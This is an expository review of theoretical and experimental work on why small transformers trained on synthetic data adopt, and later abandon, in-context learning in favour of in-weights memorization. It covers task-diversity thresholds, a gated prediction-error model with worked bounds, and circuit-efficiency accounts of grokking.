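# Theoretical models of the tradeoff between in-context and in-weights learning

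## The two strategies and the facts a theory must explain

In-context learning (ICL) and in-weights learning (IWL) are two ways a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's large language models, can arrive at an answer. In ICL, the network uses information in its prompt to solve a task, with no change to its weights. In IWL, it answers using associations stored in its weights during training. For example, a large language model can use a made-up word correctly after seeing it in two sentences (ICL), and it can name the capital of France without any examples (IWL).

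Interest in ICL dates from 2020, when OpenAI's language model GPT-3 showed the ability without having been trained for it. Researchers have since studied how ICL and IWL trade off in much smaller transformers, trained on artificial data that either strategy can fit. These networks often learn ICL first and later switch to IWL, even as their performance on the training data keeps improving. Theorists have proposed several formal accounts of which strategy a network adopts and when it switches.

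### One prompt, two routes to the answer

A transformer represents each element of its input as a vector and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer normally contains two operations. Attention compares the vector at one position with the vectors at other positions and brings in a weighted mixture of information from them, with the largest weights on the closest matches. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP), an ordinary feedforward network, then transforms the vector at each position separately. Training adjusts the weights of both operations in many small steps to lower the training loss, which measures how far predictions are from the correct answers. For numerical answers, the loss is usually the squared error. For labels, it is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct label. Many training runs add weight decay, also called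 L2 regularization, a penalty proportional to the squared size of the weights.

An example from *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) shows the two strategies. The letters stand for images of handwritten characters and the numbers for their labels. Throughout training, X always has the label 23 and Y the label 24. Each prompt ends with a query, an item whose label the network must supply. The table groups identical pairs together, but they appear in mixed order in the prompts.

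| Prompt | Answer by copying from the context | Answer by recall from the weights |
|---|---|---|
| X 23 (three times), Y 24 (three times), A 0, B 1; query X | 23 | 23 |
| X 0 (four times), Y 1 (four times); query X | 0 | 23 |
| A 0, B 1, C 2, D 3, F 5, H 7, Y 24 (once each); query X | no match to copy | 23 |

The top row is a training prompt. The network can solve it by ICL, where attention finds the earlier copies of X and carries over the label beside them, or by IWL, where the weights store the association between X and 23. Both strategies give 23, so the training data doesn't force the network to use one over the other. The other two rows distinguish the two strategies, and experimenters use prompts like these as tests.

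### Three settings

Most of the theory concerns three families of artificial data. In each, K is the number of distinct tasks in the training set, N is the number of examples in the context, and d is the dimension of the inputs. K matters most because it determines how much there is to memorize.

The example above is an item-label classification task. *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization* (Nguyen and Reddy, 2024) reduces this task to its simplest form. Before training, Nguyen and Reddy draw K items, each a random vector of d Gaussian components, and give each item a label of +1 or −1 by coin toss. A training prompt consists of N item-label pairs from this pool, followed by a query that repeats one of the N items without its label. The network can copy the label from the matching pair or memorize the labels of all K items. They use d = 63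 and N = 100.

In linear regression, a task is a weight vector w with d components. Each example in a prompt pairs a random input x with the number y = w·x + ε, where ε is Gaussian noise of variance σ². All examples in a prompt share the same w, and the network must predict y for a new x. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, drew K weight vectors from a standard normal distribution and kept them fixed throughout training. Each prompt uses one of the K vectors with fresh inputs and noise. The network never receives the vectors themselves and rarely if ever receives the same prompt twice, but it can memorize the hidden list of tasks.

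The last setting uses Markov chains, random sequences in which the next state depends only on the current one. A table of transition probabilities defines each chain. Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, generated K random tables over ten states, with K between 4 and 2,048, and trained a two-layer transformer to predict the next state in sequences of 512 states. A network that has stored the K tables can infer from the sequence so far which table produced it, then read the next-state probabilities from that table. A network that hasn't stored them can count transitions. If the sequence has left state 3 five times and went to state 7 four of those times, the best estimate of the probability of moving from 3 to 7 under a uniform prior is (1 + 4)/(10 + 5), or one third.

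The choice between the two strategies exists because K is finite. In its main experiments, *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) gives every context its own rule for assigning labels, or about 410 million different rules over 200,000 batches of 2,048 contexts. No network of ordinary size could memorize that many rules, so ICL is the only workable strategy.

### The memorizing and the generalizing predictor

For regression and Markov chains, one can write down exactly what an ideal learner of each type would output. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) defines both ideal learners for all such settings using Bayesian inference, which combines a prior (the probability of each task before any example) with the evidence in the prompt. The memorizing predictor's prior covers only the K training tasks, while the generalizing predictor's prior is the full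 distribution from which those tasks came.

In linear regression the memorizing predictor is the discrete minimum mean squared error estimator, or dMMSE. It averages the K stored vectors $w_1, \dots, w_K$, each weighted by how well it fits the examples in the prompt:

$$\hat w_{\text{dMMSE}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k\, w_k, \qquad p_k = \frac{\exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(y_i - w_k^\top x_i)^2\right)}{\sum_{l=1}^{K}\exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(y_i - w_l^\top x_i)^2\right)}$$

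The generalizing predictor is ridge regression, a standard method that fits a line to the examples while shrinking the coefficients slightly towards zero. With the N inputs as the rows of a matrix X and the N targets in a vector y, it is

$$\hat w_{\text{ridge}} = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I_d)^{-1} X^\top y$$

where $I_d$ is the d-by-d identity matrix. Either estimate gives a prediction when multiplied by the query input. The K training vectors appear nowhere in the ridge formula.

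An example with two training tasks shows how much the predictors can differ. Let d = 1, let the training tasks be w = 1 and w = −1, and let σ² = 0.25. Suppose every input in the prompt is x = 1 and the noise happens to be zero. If the true task is a new one, w = 0.5, each example has y = 0.5. After one example, the squared distance between y and the prediction of the task w = 1 is 0.25, and for w = −1 it is 2.25. Dividing by 2σ² = 0.5 gives exponents of −0.5 and −4.5, which give weights of about 0.982 and 0.018. The dMMSE estimate is therefore 0.982 − 0.018 = 0.964, while the ridge estimate is 0.5/(1 + 0.25) = 0.4.

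| Examples N | dMMSE, training task w = 1 | Ridge, training task w = 1 | dMMSE, new task w = 0.5 | Ridge, new task w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.999 | 0.800 | 0.964 | 0.400 |
| 4 | 1.000 | 0.941 | 1.000 | 0.471 |
| 16 | 1.000 | 0.985 | 1.000 | 0.492 |

On a training task, dMMSE is almost exactly right after one example, while ridge needs many. On the new task, ridge approaches 0.5 with more examples, but dMMSE moves away from 0.5 because the added examples concentrate its weight on the nearest stored task.

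The memorizing predictor also uses the prompt, but only to select among stored tasks. The distinction between ICL and IWL is clearer in the item-label setting, where recall requires only the query. Wurgaft and colleagues nevertheless treat IWL as memorizing and ICL as generalizing, as does most of the theoretical literature.

It follows from the definitions that no predictor can have a lower expected training loss than the memorizing one. For squared error, the best possible prediction from a given prompt is the average of y over everything that could have produced that prompt, and on the training distribution this average is dMMSE. Any other predictor f pays for its distance from it:

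$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f - y)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(f_{\text{dMMSE}} - y)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(f - f_{\text{dMMSE}})^2\big]$$

Here 𝔼 is the average over prompts from the K training tasks. The cross term vanishes because the error of dMMSE averages to zero for every prompt. The training loss of ridge therefore exceeds that of dMMSE by exactly the mean squared gap between their predictions. This gap shrinks as K grows and the training tasks cover more of the full distribution. The same argument holds for next-state prediction under cross-entropy, with the squared gap replaced by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another.

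This makes generalization hard to understand. Training lowers the loss, but the predictor with the lowest loss fails on new tasks. Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, call this paradoxical and point out the same problem in image generators, where a diffusion model that fully optimized its training objective would only reproduce its training images. Any generalization must come from the learner's failure to reach the optimum. Wurgaft and colleagues add that even if a network lacks the capacity to memorize, it could fall short of the optimum in many ways, and it is not obvious why it should settle on the one that matches the true source of the tasks.

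In item-label classification, when the context always contains an exact copy of the query, perfect copying and perfect recall both bring the loss to zero, so the loss alone doesn't explain why a model would abandon copying. Singh and colleagues conjecture that copying leaves a small loss, which recall could remove, because attention always puts some weight on positions other than the matching one. They did not test this.

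### How experimenters tell the strategies apart

In classification, the standard tests are the lower two prompts in the table of examples. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) introduced them in this form in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*. Each prompt in their ICL test contains four examples from each of two image classes that never occurred in training. The labels 0 and 1 are assigned to the classes at random for every prompt, and the query belongs to one of the two classes. The experimenters compare only the network's outputs for 0 and 1, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. Their IWL test uses classes from training with their usual labels but leaves the query's class out of the context. Guessing on this test succeeds about once in 1,600 tries.

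A network can score low on the IWL test even if its weights store some of the labels. If every training prompt contained a match for the query, a prompt without one is unfamiliar, and that alone may keep accuracy low. Singh and colleagues checked this with a variant in which the correct label appears in the context, but beside the wrong item. Scores on that variant started to rise earlier than on the standard test. They also tried a stricter ICL test that swaps the trained labels of X and Y within the prompt, so that copying gives 24 for X and recall gives 23. The decline of ICL became visible sooner on this test.

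For regression and Markov chains, researchers can compare the network's outputs directly with those of the two ideal predictors. Wurgaft and colleagues condense the comparison into a relative distance. Let h be the network, G the generalizing predictor, M the memorizing predictor and D(·,·) a measure of the distance between the outputs of two predictors. Then

$$d_{\text{rel}} = \frac{r + 1}{2}, \qquad r = \frac{D(h, G) - D(h, M)}{D(G, M)}$$

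The score is 0 when the network's outputs equal those of the generalizing predictor and 1 when they equal those of the memorizing one. In the two-task example with four examples from the new task, ridge estimates a weight of 0.471 and dMMSE a weight of 1.000. A network whose outputs implied a weight of 0.6 would lie 0.129 from ridge and 0.400 from dMMSE, which gives r = −0.51 and a relative distance of 0.24. A network far from both predictors can score 0.5, as can one halfway between them, so the score should be read alongside the absolute distances, which Wurgaft and colleagues also report. In all three settings, they found that one of the two predictors describes their transformers' behaviour well for most combinations of K and training time t.

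### What the early experiments measured

The theories try to explain three observations from 2022 and 2023. The earliest concerns the training data. Chan and colleagues used Omniglot, which contains 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, each drawn 20 times. They trained a 12-layer transformer on prompts of eight image-label pairs and a query, and varied the statistics of the prompts. One of these was burstiness, the tendency of an item to occur in clusters, as a rare name does within a single news article. In the context of a bursty prompt, the query's class and one competing class each appeared three times, so the network could not simply give the most common label. A higher share of bursty prompts raised ICL and lowered IWL.

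The number of classes had a similar effect. When 90% of the prompts were bursty, increasing the number of classes from 100 to 1,600 improved ICL and weakened IWL. Both trends continued with 12,800 classes, which Chan and colleagues made by rotating and flipping the images. Each class appears less often when there are more classes, but this does not fully explain the effect on IWL. Even after the same number of exposures per class, the network trained on 1,600 classes had memorized much less.

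Chan and colleagues then made some classes more common than others using a power law, in which the class of rank x occurs with probability proportional to $x^{-\alpha}$. With α = 0, where all 12,800 classes are equally rare, the network showed strong ICL and no IWL. Greater skew reduced ICL and raised IWL for the ten most common classes, so it is not quite right to summarize the result as skewed data favouring ICL, as people sometimes do. A network showed high levels of both only near α = 1, roughly the skew of word frequencies in natural language, and even there it never memorized the rare classes. The many rare classes sustain ICL, while the few common ones make up enough of the data (about 29% for the top ten at α = 1, by the formula) for the network to learn them in its weights.

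Architecture also mattered. Recurrent networks of the same size, which process a sequence one element at a time and have no attention, never performed above chance on the ICL test.

A theory must also explain the task-diversity threshold. Raventós and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on linear regression with d = 8, up to N = 16 examples and noise variance 0.25, for 500,000 steps of 256 prompts each. With up to about K = 64 training tasks, the network's loss matched that of dMMSE, which is optimal on the training tasks and poor on new ones. At higher K, the network moved towards ridge regression and clearly outperformed dMMSE on new tasks, but its training loss was higher than it could have been.

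To locate the boundary, they gave the network more training prompts without adding tasks. The extra prompts brought the network closer to dMMSE only up to a K between 2^14 and 2^15 (about 16,000 to 33,000 tasks). Above that range they brought it closer to ridge, although more practice on the same tasks would be expected to favor dMMSE at any K. Too little practice is an unlikely explanation, since at 2^15 tasks even the shortest of these runs included about 3,900 prompts per task. The network also outperformed a version of dMMSE that blurred each stored task by the best possible amount, so it was not behaving like a memorizer with imprecise memory. The threshold grew slowly with the dimension of the problem, to roughly 2^15 tasks at d = 16 and 2^16 at d = 32.

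Other settings also have thresholds, but at very different values of K. Nguyen and Reddy found a sharp change from IWL to ICL near 10,000 item-label pairs in a one-layer transformer, and Park and colleagues found a threshold near 64 Markov chains. A theory therefore has to derive the threshold from the details of the task and the network.

The remaining observation is transience, the loss of ICL after it has appeared. Chan and colleagues had already seen ICL fade in networks trained with few bursty prompts. This was unsurprising, because copying cannot answer a prompt that contains no match, and a network trained on such prompts has to memorize. Singh and colleagues ruled out this explanation by making every training prompt bursty. They kept 1,600 classes with 20 images each and the same 12-layer design, and trained for up to 50 million steps, compared with 500,000 in the earlier experiments.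 Accuracy on the ICL test peaked and then fell, while IWL accuracy rose slowly. The training loss continued to fall, so monitoring it alone would not have revealed the decline in ICL. Repetition of the data cannot explain the decline either, because there are more than 10^27 possible prompts and the network saw only a tiny fraction of them.

With more classes, ICL peaked higher and declined more slowly. More images per class also raised the peak, up to a point, but made the decline steeper. A skew of α = 1 delayed the peak considerably, and with α = 2 ICL never appeared. Singh and colleagues repeated the experiment, replacing the images with items built from the word-piece vectors of LLaMA, Meta's family of language models. ICL was transient in all eight of these datasets and faded earlier than with images. Moderate weight decay stopped the decline for as long as they trained, but making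 the models deeper did not.

Transience also occurs in the other settings. With 128 Markov chains, Park and colleagues saw the error drop on both trained and new chains after about 600 steps, then later rise on the new chains only. In linear regression, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, found that networks trained with an intermediate number of tasks first behave like ridge regression and then specialize to their training tasks. *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (2026) reports the same sequence for small K. It also reports that removing memorized information from a trained network's weights recovered roughly half of the performance on new tasks lost since the network's best point, which suggests that ICL is not lost completely.

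Raventós and colleagues measured the timing of this turn. In a smaller, four-layer network with a threshold between 2^11 and 2^12 tasks, the training step at which the outputs were closest to ridge grew as K^0.47 for K up to 2^10, so doubling K delayed the turn by about 39%. For larger K they saw no turn, even after two million steps, and they took this break in the pattern as evidence that training follows a different course above the threshold. They acknowledged that their runs were finite and that the learning rate shrank towards the end, which slows any late change. In the classification experiments of Singh and colleagues, by contrast, ICL still declined with 12,800 classes, though more slowly. The 2023 experiments could not determine whether there is a value of K above which a network never goes back to memorizing, or whether a larger K only delays the return.

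## Choosing by prediction error

A network might switch from copying to recall simply because recall becomes more accurate. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024) formalized this idea in *Toward Understanding In-Context vs. In-Weight Learning*. (Bryan Chan, the first author, is not the Chan who led the 2022 Omniglot experiments.) The model has one predictor for each strategy and a gate that chooses between them for each prompt, so a network can recall the labels of some items while copying the labels of others.

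### Two predictors and a gate

The task is to classify items using C possible labels. Each item x has a true distribution over labels, y\*(x), which puts nearly all its probability on one label when there is little label noise. Each time x appears, in the context or as the query, its label is drawn anew from y\*(x).

The in-weights predictor g is a table with one row of label probabilities per item. It ignores the context. One standard way to fill in a row is the Krichevsky–Trofimov estimator, which adds one half to the count of every label:

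$$g(x)_i = \frac{n_i + 1/2}{n + C/2}$$

Here n is the number of times x has been the query in training, and $n_i$ is how many of those times its label was i. With ten labels, if x has been the query 100 times and always had the same label, the table gives that label a probability of 100.5/105, or 0.957.

The in-context predictor h is a simplified induction head, an attention circuit that copies the label beside an earlier match. It averages the context labels, with more weight on items that resemble the query:

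$$h(\tilde x) = \epsilon \mathbf{1} + (1 - C\epsilon)\sum_{j=1}^{N} a_j\, y_j, \qquad a_j = \frac{\exp(-\lVert x_j - x\rVert_A)}{\sum_{l=1}^{N}\exp(-\lVert x_l - x\rVert_A)}$$

Here $\tilde x$ is the whole prompt, and $y_j$ is a vector with a 1 in the position of the j-th context label and 0 elsewhere. The small constant ε gives every label some probability, so the loss is never infinite. The matrix A rescales distances between items, and training can adjust it up to a maximum size B. Items have length at most 1, so no rescaled distance exceeds 2√B. With B = 1, an exact match gets at most e² (about 7.4) times the weight of any other item.

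The gate α mixes the two predictions:

$$f(\tilde x) = \alpha(\tilde x)\, g(x) + (1 - \alpha(\tilde x))\, h(\tilde x)$$

An ideal gate would equal 1 wherever g's expected loss on new data is no higher than h's, and 0 everywhere else.

### Why one error falls and the other has a floor

The expected cross-entropy of the table has two parts. One is the entropy of y\*(x), the loss that label noise makes unavoidable. The other is the excess from estimating the probabilities with limited data. Chan, Chen and colleagues put this excess at no more than

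$$\frac{C-1}{2}\cdot\frac{\log n}{n} + O(1/n)$$

with natural logarithms throughout. The factor C − 1 is the number of free probabilities in a row. As n grows, the observed frequencies approach the true ones and the excess goes to zero.

More training does not add information to a prompt, so h has no such guarantee. Suppose k of the N context labels are irrelevant, meaning that they differ from the correct one, and that labels have no noise. As long as at least one label is relevant, the loss of h lies between two bounds:

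$$\frac{k(1-\epsilon C)}{k + (N-k)e^{2\sqrt{B}}} + \epsilon(C-1) \;\le\; \text{loss of } h \;\le\; -\log\left((1-\epsilon C)\frac{N-k}{N} + \epsilon\right)$$

The upper bound corresponds to attention that weights all N positions equally, and the lower bound to the sharpest attention that B allows, with every irrelevant item as far from the query as possible. The proof assumes that each relevant label is next to an exact copy of the query. If none of the labels is relevant, h gives the correct label probability ε, so its loss is log(1/ε), or about 6.9 for ε = 0.001.

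Training can lower the loss of h by adjusting A, but not below the lower bound. This bound comes largely from the cap on B. Without the cap, attention could become arbitrarily sharp and only the term ε(C − 1) would remain. The prediction that recall eventually does better therefore depends on the assumed limit on how precisely a network can attend, and on label noise being low.

### How many sightings recall needs

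Chan, Chen and colleagues plot the bounds with N = 8, C = 10, ε = 0.001 and B = 1. The true distribution gives one label a probability of 0.999 and divides the rest equally among the other nine. Its entropy is 0.0101, so the table's loss is roughly 0.0101 + 4.5 log(n)/n.

With one irrelevant label, the lower bound on copying's error is 0.99/(1 + 7e²) + 0.009 = 0.0278, and the upper bound is −log(0.99 × 7/8 + 0.001) = 0.1424. The table matches the upper bound at n = 176 sightings, if attention is uniform, and the lower bound at n = 1,926, if attention is as sharp as possible. The same calculation for other values of k gives the following.

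| Irrelevant labels k | Lower bound on copying loss | Upper bound on copying loss | Sightings before recall wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0090 | 0.0090 | never |
| 1 | 0.0278 | 0.1424 | 176 to 1,926 |
| 2 | 0.0517 | 0.2964 | 66 to 710 |
| 3 | 0.0834 | 0.4784 | 34 to 362 |

The "never" for k = 0 arises because the bounds on copying assume noiseless labels, while the table's loss includes the noise. In one of every 1,000 queries, the label is one of the nine unlikely ones, and copying then incurs a loss of about 6.9, which adds about 0.007 to its average loss. With this loss included, recall beats copying at k = 0 after about 6,800 sightings, and the longer estimate for k = 1 drops from 1,926 to about 1,300.

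The factor log n makes a larger difference. Chan, Chen and colleagues present the formula as the error of a predictor that has seen n samples. But *Competitive Distribution Estimation* (Orlitsky and Suresh, 2015) gives the best achievable worst-case error after n samples as (C − 1)/(2n) for large n, with no logarithm. Over the first n predictions, these errors add up to roughly ((C − 1)/2) log n. The published formula is therefore the average of the errors over all n predictions, and it overstates the error of the final table because it includes the poor early predictions.

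| Measure of the table's error, k = 1 | Recall beats uniform attention | Recall beats the sharpest attention |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the first n predictions, 4.5 log(n)/n | 176 | 1,926 |
| Error after n sightings, worst-case rate 4.5/n | 34 | 255 |
| Error after n sightings, computed for the example's own label distribution | 31 | 215 |

The bottom row uses the Krichevsky–Trofimov estimator directly to avoid using a large-n formula when n is small. All three rows leave out the label-noise correction to copying. On a fresh test, recall would be better than the sharpest possible copying after about 215 sightings, roughly a ninth of the number implied by the published rate. Which number matters for training depends on which errors the gate responds to.

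### How training can approximate the ideal gate

A network in training has no access to its test error, but Chan, Chen and colleagues use the theory of online learning to show that it does not need this access. In online learning, a learner receives one example at a time, predicts, observes the loss and only then updates. Because the learner has not yet learned from the example it is predicting, its training losses serve as a running estimate of its test error.

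The regret of a learner is its total loss over T training prompts minus the total loss of the best fixed setting, chosen with hindsight. A learner is "no-regret" if its regret grows more slowly than T, so that the average excess loss per prompt goes to zero. If regret were equal to √T, the average excess would be 0.01 after 10,000 prompts and 0.001 after a million.

The procedure trains g and h each on its own loss. For a given prompt, it trains the gate α to minimize α(loss of g − loss of h). In hindsight, the best fixed gate is 1 for every prompt on which g had the lower total loss and 0 for the rest.

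The proof compares the full model with the best combination of table, induction head and gate. Because the loss is convex, the loss of a mixture of two predictions is at most the same mixture of their losses. The excess loss then splits into a part due to the gate's mistakes and a part due to the predictors still learning:

$$\text{Regret}(f) \le \text{Regret}(\alpha) + \text{Regret}(g) + \text{Regret}(h)$$

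The term for g covers only the prompts where recall is the better choice, and the term for h covers the rest. If all three learners are no-regret, the model's average loss approaches that of the best combination.

Ordinary gradient descent easily meets this condition for g and α, because each row of the table is a separate convex problem and the gate's objective is linear. Chan, Chen and colleagues assume the condition for h, and acknowledge that they leave out the difficulty of learning the in-context predictor. A real transformer must learn how to copy before it can use copying to make predictions.

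The guarantee for the gate also weakens as prompts repeat less often. Its regret bound is of order √(MT), where M is the number of distinct prompts. If prompts never repeat, M equals T and the bound grows as fast as T, so it guarantees nothing. The experiments of Singh and colleagues came close to this case. A useful gate therefore has to generalize from one prompt to similar ones. The paper's appendix covers such gates by assuming that they have finitely many parameters and that the loss is convex in them, but for transformers the loss is generally not convex.

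The best gate in hindsight compares total losses, so the averages with the logarithm apply to it. In the example, such a gate would keep copying until between 176 and 1,926 sightings, even though recall would do better on a fresh test after 31 to 215. A gate that gave more weight to recent losses would switch to recall sooner.

The procedure also trains g on every prompt, even when the gate selects h. A transformer normally has a single loss for the whole network, so once copying answers a prompt well, little error is left for recall to learn from. The model leaves out such effects because it describes a choice between two strategies that improve independently.

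### Common and rare items

Because the table learns each row separately, the time of the switch depends on how often an item appears. Suppose an item needs n\* sightings before recall wins, makes up a fraction p of the queries, and each training step uses b prompts. The switch then comes at step

$$t^* = \frac{n^*}{b\,p}$$

If K items are equally common, p = 1/K and the switching time is proportional to K. If frequencies follow a power law with exponent 1, p is inversely proportional to an item's rank, so the thousandth most common item takes a thousand times as long to switch from copying to recall as the most common one. Between those times, the network recalls the common items and copies the rare ones. This would explain why Chan, Santoro and colleagues found both abilities together in skewed data. It also implies that the network will eventually recall the rare items too, as long as they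 keep appearing and recall eventually has the lower error.

In a more recent theoretical paper, *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) study attention-only transformers on data in which only common tokens have fixed partners to memorize. ICL is therefore the only strategy that works for rare tokens.

### Tests on synthetic data

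Chan, Chen and colleagues trained a transformer with two layers and one attention head per layer on ten classes, five common and five rare. The common classes supplied 90% of the queries. Each class had a fixed prototype, a random point on a 64-dimensional sphere, and each item was its class's prototype plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. The context contained a single item-label pair, which came from the query's class in 90% of the prompts. They varied the number of training prompts from 2^6 to 2^20 (64 to about a million), usually with 50,000 updates of 32 prompts, and repeated each run with five random seeds. In these runs, they use "transience" to mean the loss of ICL as the training set grows, which need not be the same as its loss over time.

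To estimate the error of each strategy, they trained two more transformers of the same design, one only on irrelevant contexts, so that it had to memorize, and the other only on relevant contexts. At test time, they rotated the labels within the common classes and within the rare classes to distinguish copying from recall.

At σ = 0.2, the network copied when the training set was small and lost this ability as the set grew, at about the sizes where the memorizing transformer's error fell to the copying transformer's. The loss came earlier for common classes, so at intermediate sizes the network recalled common classes and copied rare ones, as the model predicts. At σ = 0.4, the memorizing transformer remained worse at every size and ICL never disappeared. When the number of rare classes increased from 5 to 95, ICL persisted in larger training sets, but not in the largest. ICL also lasted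 somewhat longer when common and rare classes were equally frequent.

Attention patterns changed along with the behaviour. The first layer attended to the context label in a network trained on 2^10 prompts, but to the query in one trained on 2^20.

The researchers also built the gated model, using small feedforward networks for g and α. Its gate moved towards recall when g had the lower error. This is the most direct confirmation of the mechanism, but the two predictors and the gate were built into the network. A gated recurrent unit, a type of recurrent network, showed similar trends to the transformer. The recurrent networks of 2022 did not, but they had eight context pairs instead of one.

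Other results show why it matters that the theory leaves out how h is learned. With four context pairs, of which only one was relevant, the transformer never showed ICL. Even the transformer trained only on relevant contexts ended up memorizing, so the "copying" transformer's performance does not always measure how well copying could work.

To test label noise, the researchers removed the item noise and changed a label to that of the next class with probability 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1. The memorizing transformer did better at the two lower noise levels, and the copying transformer did better at the highest. Yet in their own calculation for two classes, copying has the higher error rate if the noise is independent. If each label is wrong with probability p and the context has one relevant pair, recall errs with probability p and copying with probability 2p(1 − p), or 10% and 18% at p = 0.1. Copying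 can still do better if the context and the query share the same random label, or if the table has seen too little data to average out the noise.

### Tests on handwritten characters

For Omniglot, Chan, Chen and colleagues made 20 classes common and the remaining 1,603 rare. They trained on 10^4 to 10^6 prompts for 100,000 updates, with two context pairs per prompt and three random seeds. ICL appeared on the rare classes and faded as the training set grew, even without added noise. It never appeared on the common classes.

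How often the network sees each class may explain this. In 100,000 updates of 32 prompts, each rare class is the query about 200 times. A common class reaches that number within the first 200 updates, probably before the network could learn to copy. When the researchers tracked single runs, they also saw ICL on rare classes rise and then decline, so the effect does not depend only on the size of the training set.

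However, the formula for the table doesn't fit these numbers. With C = 1,623, it gives an excess loss of about 21 after 200 sightings, while uniform guessing has a loss of only 7.4. By then, the Krichevsky–Trofimov table would give the correct label a probability of only about 0.2. The table has to allow for any label distribution, whereas a network can learn that each class has just one label and can share visual features between classes. The order in which common and rare classes switch is therefore better evidence for the account than any specific number of sightings.

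One result contradicts the prediction-error account. With strong image noise (σ = 1.0), the memorizing transformer never had a lower error than the copying one, yet the network still lost ICL as the training set grew. Chan, Chen and colleagues call this their most surprising result. Comparing the errors doesn't explain why the network lost ICL, unless the separately trained transformers misrepresent the two strategies inside the network.

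### Fine-tuning Gemini Nano

The last experiment used Gemini Nano 1, a Google language model with 1.8 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned it on eight questions about where a person lives, half with real names and cities and half with invented ones. One question asked where Kaitlyn lives, and the answer was Kingston. After fine-tuning, the model correctly answered all four questions with real names and two of the four with invented names. Before fine-tuning, it had answered none correctly.

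They then added a contradictory sentence to each question, such as "Kaitlyn lives in Kjheergg", naming an imaginary city. The original model copied Kjheergg all eight times. The fine-tuned model copied it four times and gave the memorized answer twice, for Kaitlyn and for an invented name. Its other two outputs, "Kxxh" and "Kjee", matched neither answer. Fine-tuning made the memorized city more probable for all eight names. For Kaitlyn, the probability of Kingston rose from less than one in a billion to about 0.89. When the contradictory sentence named Toronto instead, the fine-tuned model nearly always copied it.

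The experiment shows that a few memorized facts can override information in a real language model's prompt. It is weaker evidence for the gated model, because it never varied the relative error of the two strategies. None of the fine-tuning questions came with a helpful context, so training could only reward recall. The experiment also had just eight examples and no comparison model fine-tuned on unrelated facts, so general damage to the model's ability to copy could also explain part of the result. The two garbled answers are consistent with such damage.

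### When both strategies can reach the same error

The account predicts that in-context learning will be transient when recall eventually has the lower error. Recall has an advantage in most of these experiments because one prompt in ten has no relevant context, so copying must fail there. Chan, Chen and colleagues suggest that ordinary language-model training is similar, since the start of a document offers no useful context. They add that if the gate varies smoothly between similar prompts, a preference for recall could spread to prompts where copying works equally well.

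Singh and colleagues had removed this advantage by putting a match in every training prompt. Chan, Chen and colleagues tested that case by training on 10^7 prompts with only relevant contexts and no noise, so that either strategy could bring the error to zero. ICL persisted through millions of updates on synthetic data with one context pair. On Omniglot with two pairs, it weakened after a few million updates but did not vanish.

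They leave this difference unexplained. If both errors go to zero, the outcome depends on which strategy is slightly better at each finite point in training, and they can't reliably measure this because a transformer trained only on relevant contexts may itself use recall. They consider two possible reasons for the difference. Singh and colleagues suspected that attention is too diffuse, which would leave copying with a small permanent error on Omniglot. In the synthetic task, the context holds only one label to copy, which may make copying slightly easier than recall.

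## Circuit efficiency and reverse grokking

When copying and recall both answer every training prompt correctly, prediction error can't determine which strategy a model uses. The size of the weights each strategy needs could determine it instead. Researchers developed this idea to explain grokking, in which a model first memorizes its training data and only later generalizes. This is roughly the reverse of what happens to in-context learning.

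A network that groks reaches near-perfect training accuracy early but fails on new data. Much later, after the training loss has flattened, it begins to generalize. According to *ILDR* (2026), the network's internal representations continue to reorganize during this plateau. *ExPLAIND* (2025) describes a typical case in which a transformer learned to add two numbers modulo 113 (so that 100 + 20 gives 7). By about step 800, its training accuracy was nearly perfect, but its test accuracy was still close to zero. Test accuracy reached 100% at step 1,939.

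### Confidence per unit of weight

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) describes grokking as a competition between two circuits, sets of weights that each carry out one strategy. Logits are the scores a network gives to the possible labels before converting them into probabilities. Once the network classifies every training example correctly, larger logits still lower the cross-entropy by making its answers more confident. Reducing the cross-entropy therefore pushes the weights up, while weight decay pushes them down. A circuit is efficient if it produces large logits with a small parameter norm, the square root of the sum of its squared weights. When two circuits both fit the training data, shifting strength to the more efficient one can keep the logits the same and reduce the weight decay penalty.

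Grokking then requires that the network can fit the training data with either a generalizing or a memorizing circuit, and that the generalizing circuit is more efficient but slower to learn.

Varma and colleagues showed that these ingredients are sufficient in a simulation with the loss

$$L = L_{\text{CE}}(w_G + w_M) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\left[\left(w_G^{1/\kappa} P_G\right)^2 + \left(w_M^{1/\kappa} P_M\right)^2\right]$$

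Here $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy, and $w_G$ and $w_M$ are the logits that the generalizing and memorizing circuits add to the correct label. $P_G$ and $P_M$ are the norms each circuit needs to produce a logit of 1, and λ is the weight-decay coefficient. The exponent κ stands for depth, because scaling all the weights of a simple κ-layer network by c scales its output by $c^\kappa$.

If κ is at least 2, the loss is lowest when the more efficient circuit has all the strength. If κ is below 2, both circuits keep some strength, in proportion to $P^{-2\kappa/(2-\kappa)}$. The simulation used κ = 1.2, $P_G = 1$ and $P_M = 2$, which makes the exponent −3, so the generalizing circuit ends up eight times as strong as the memorizing one.

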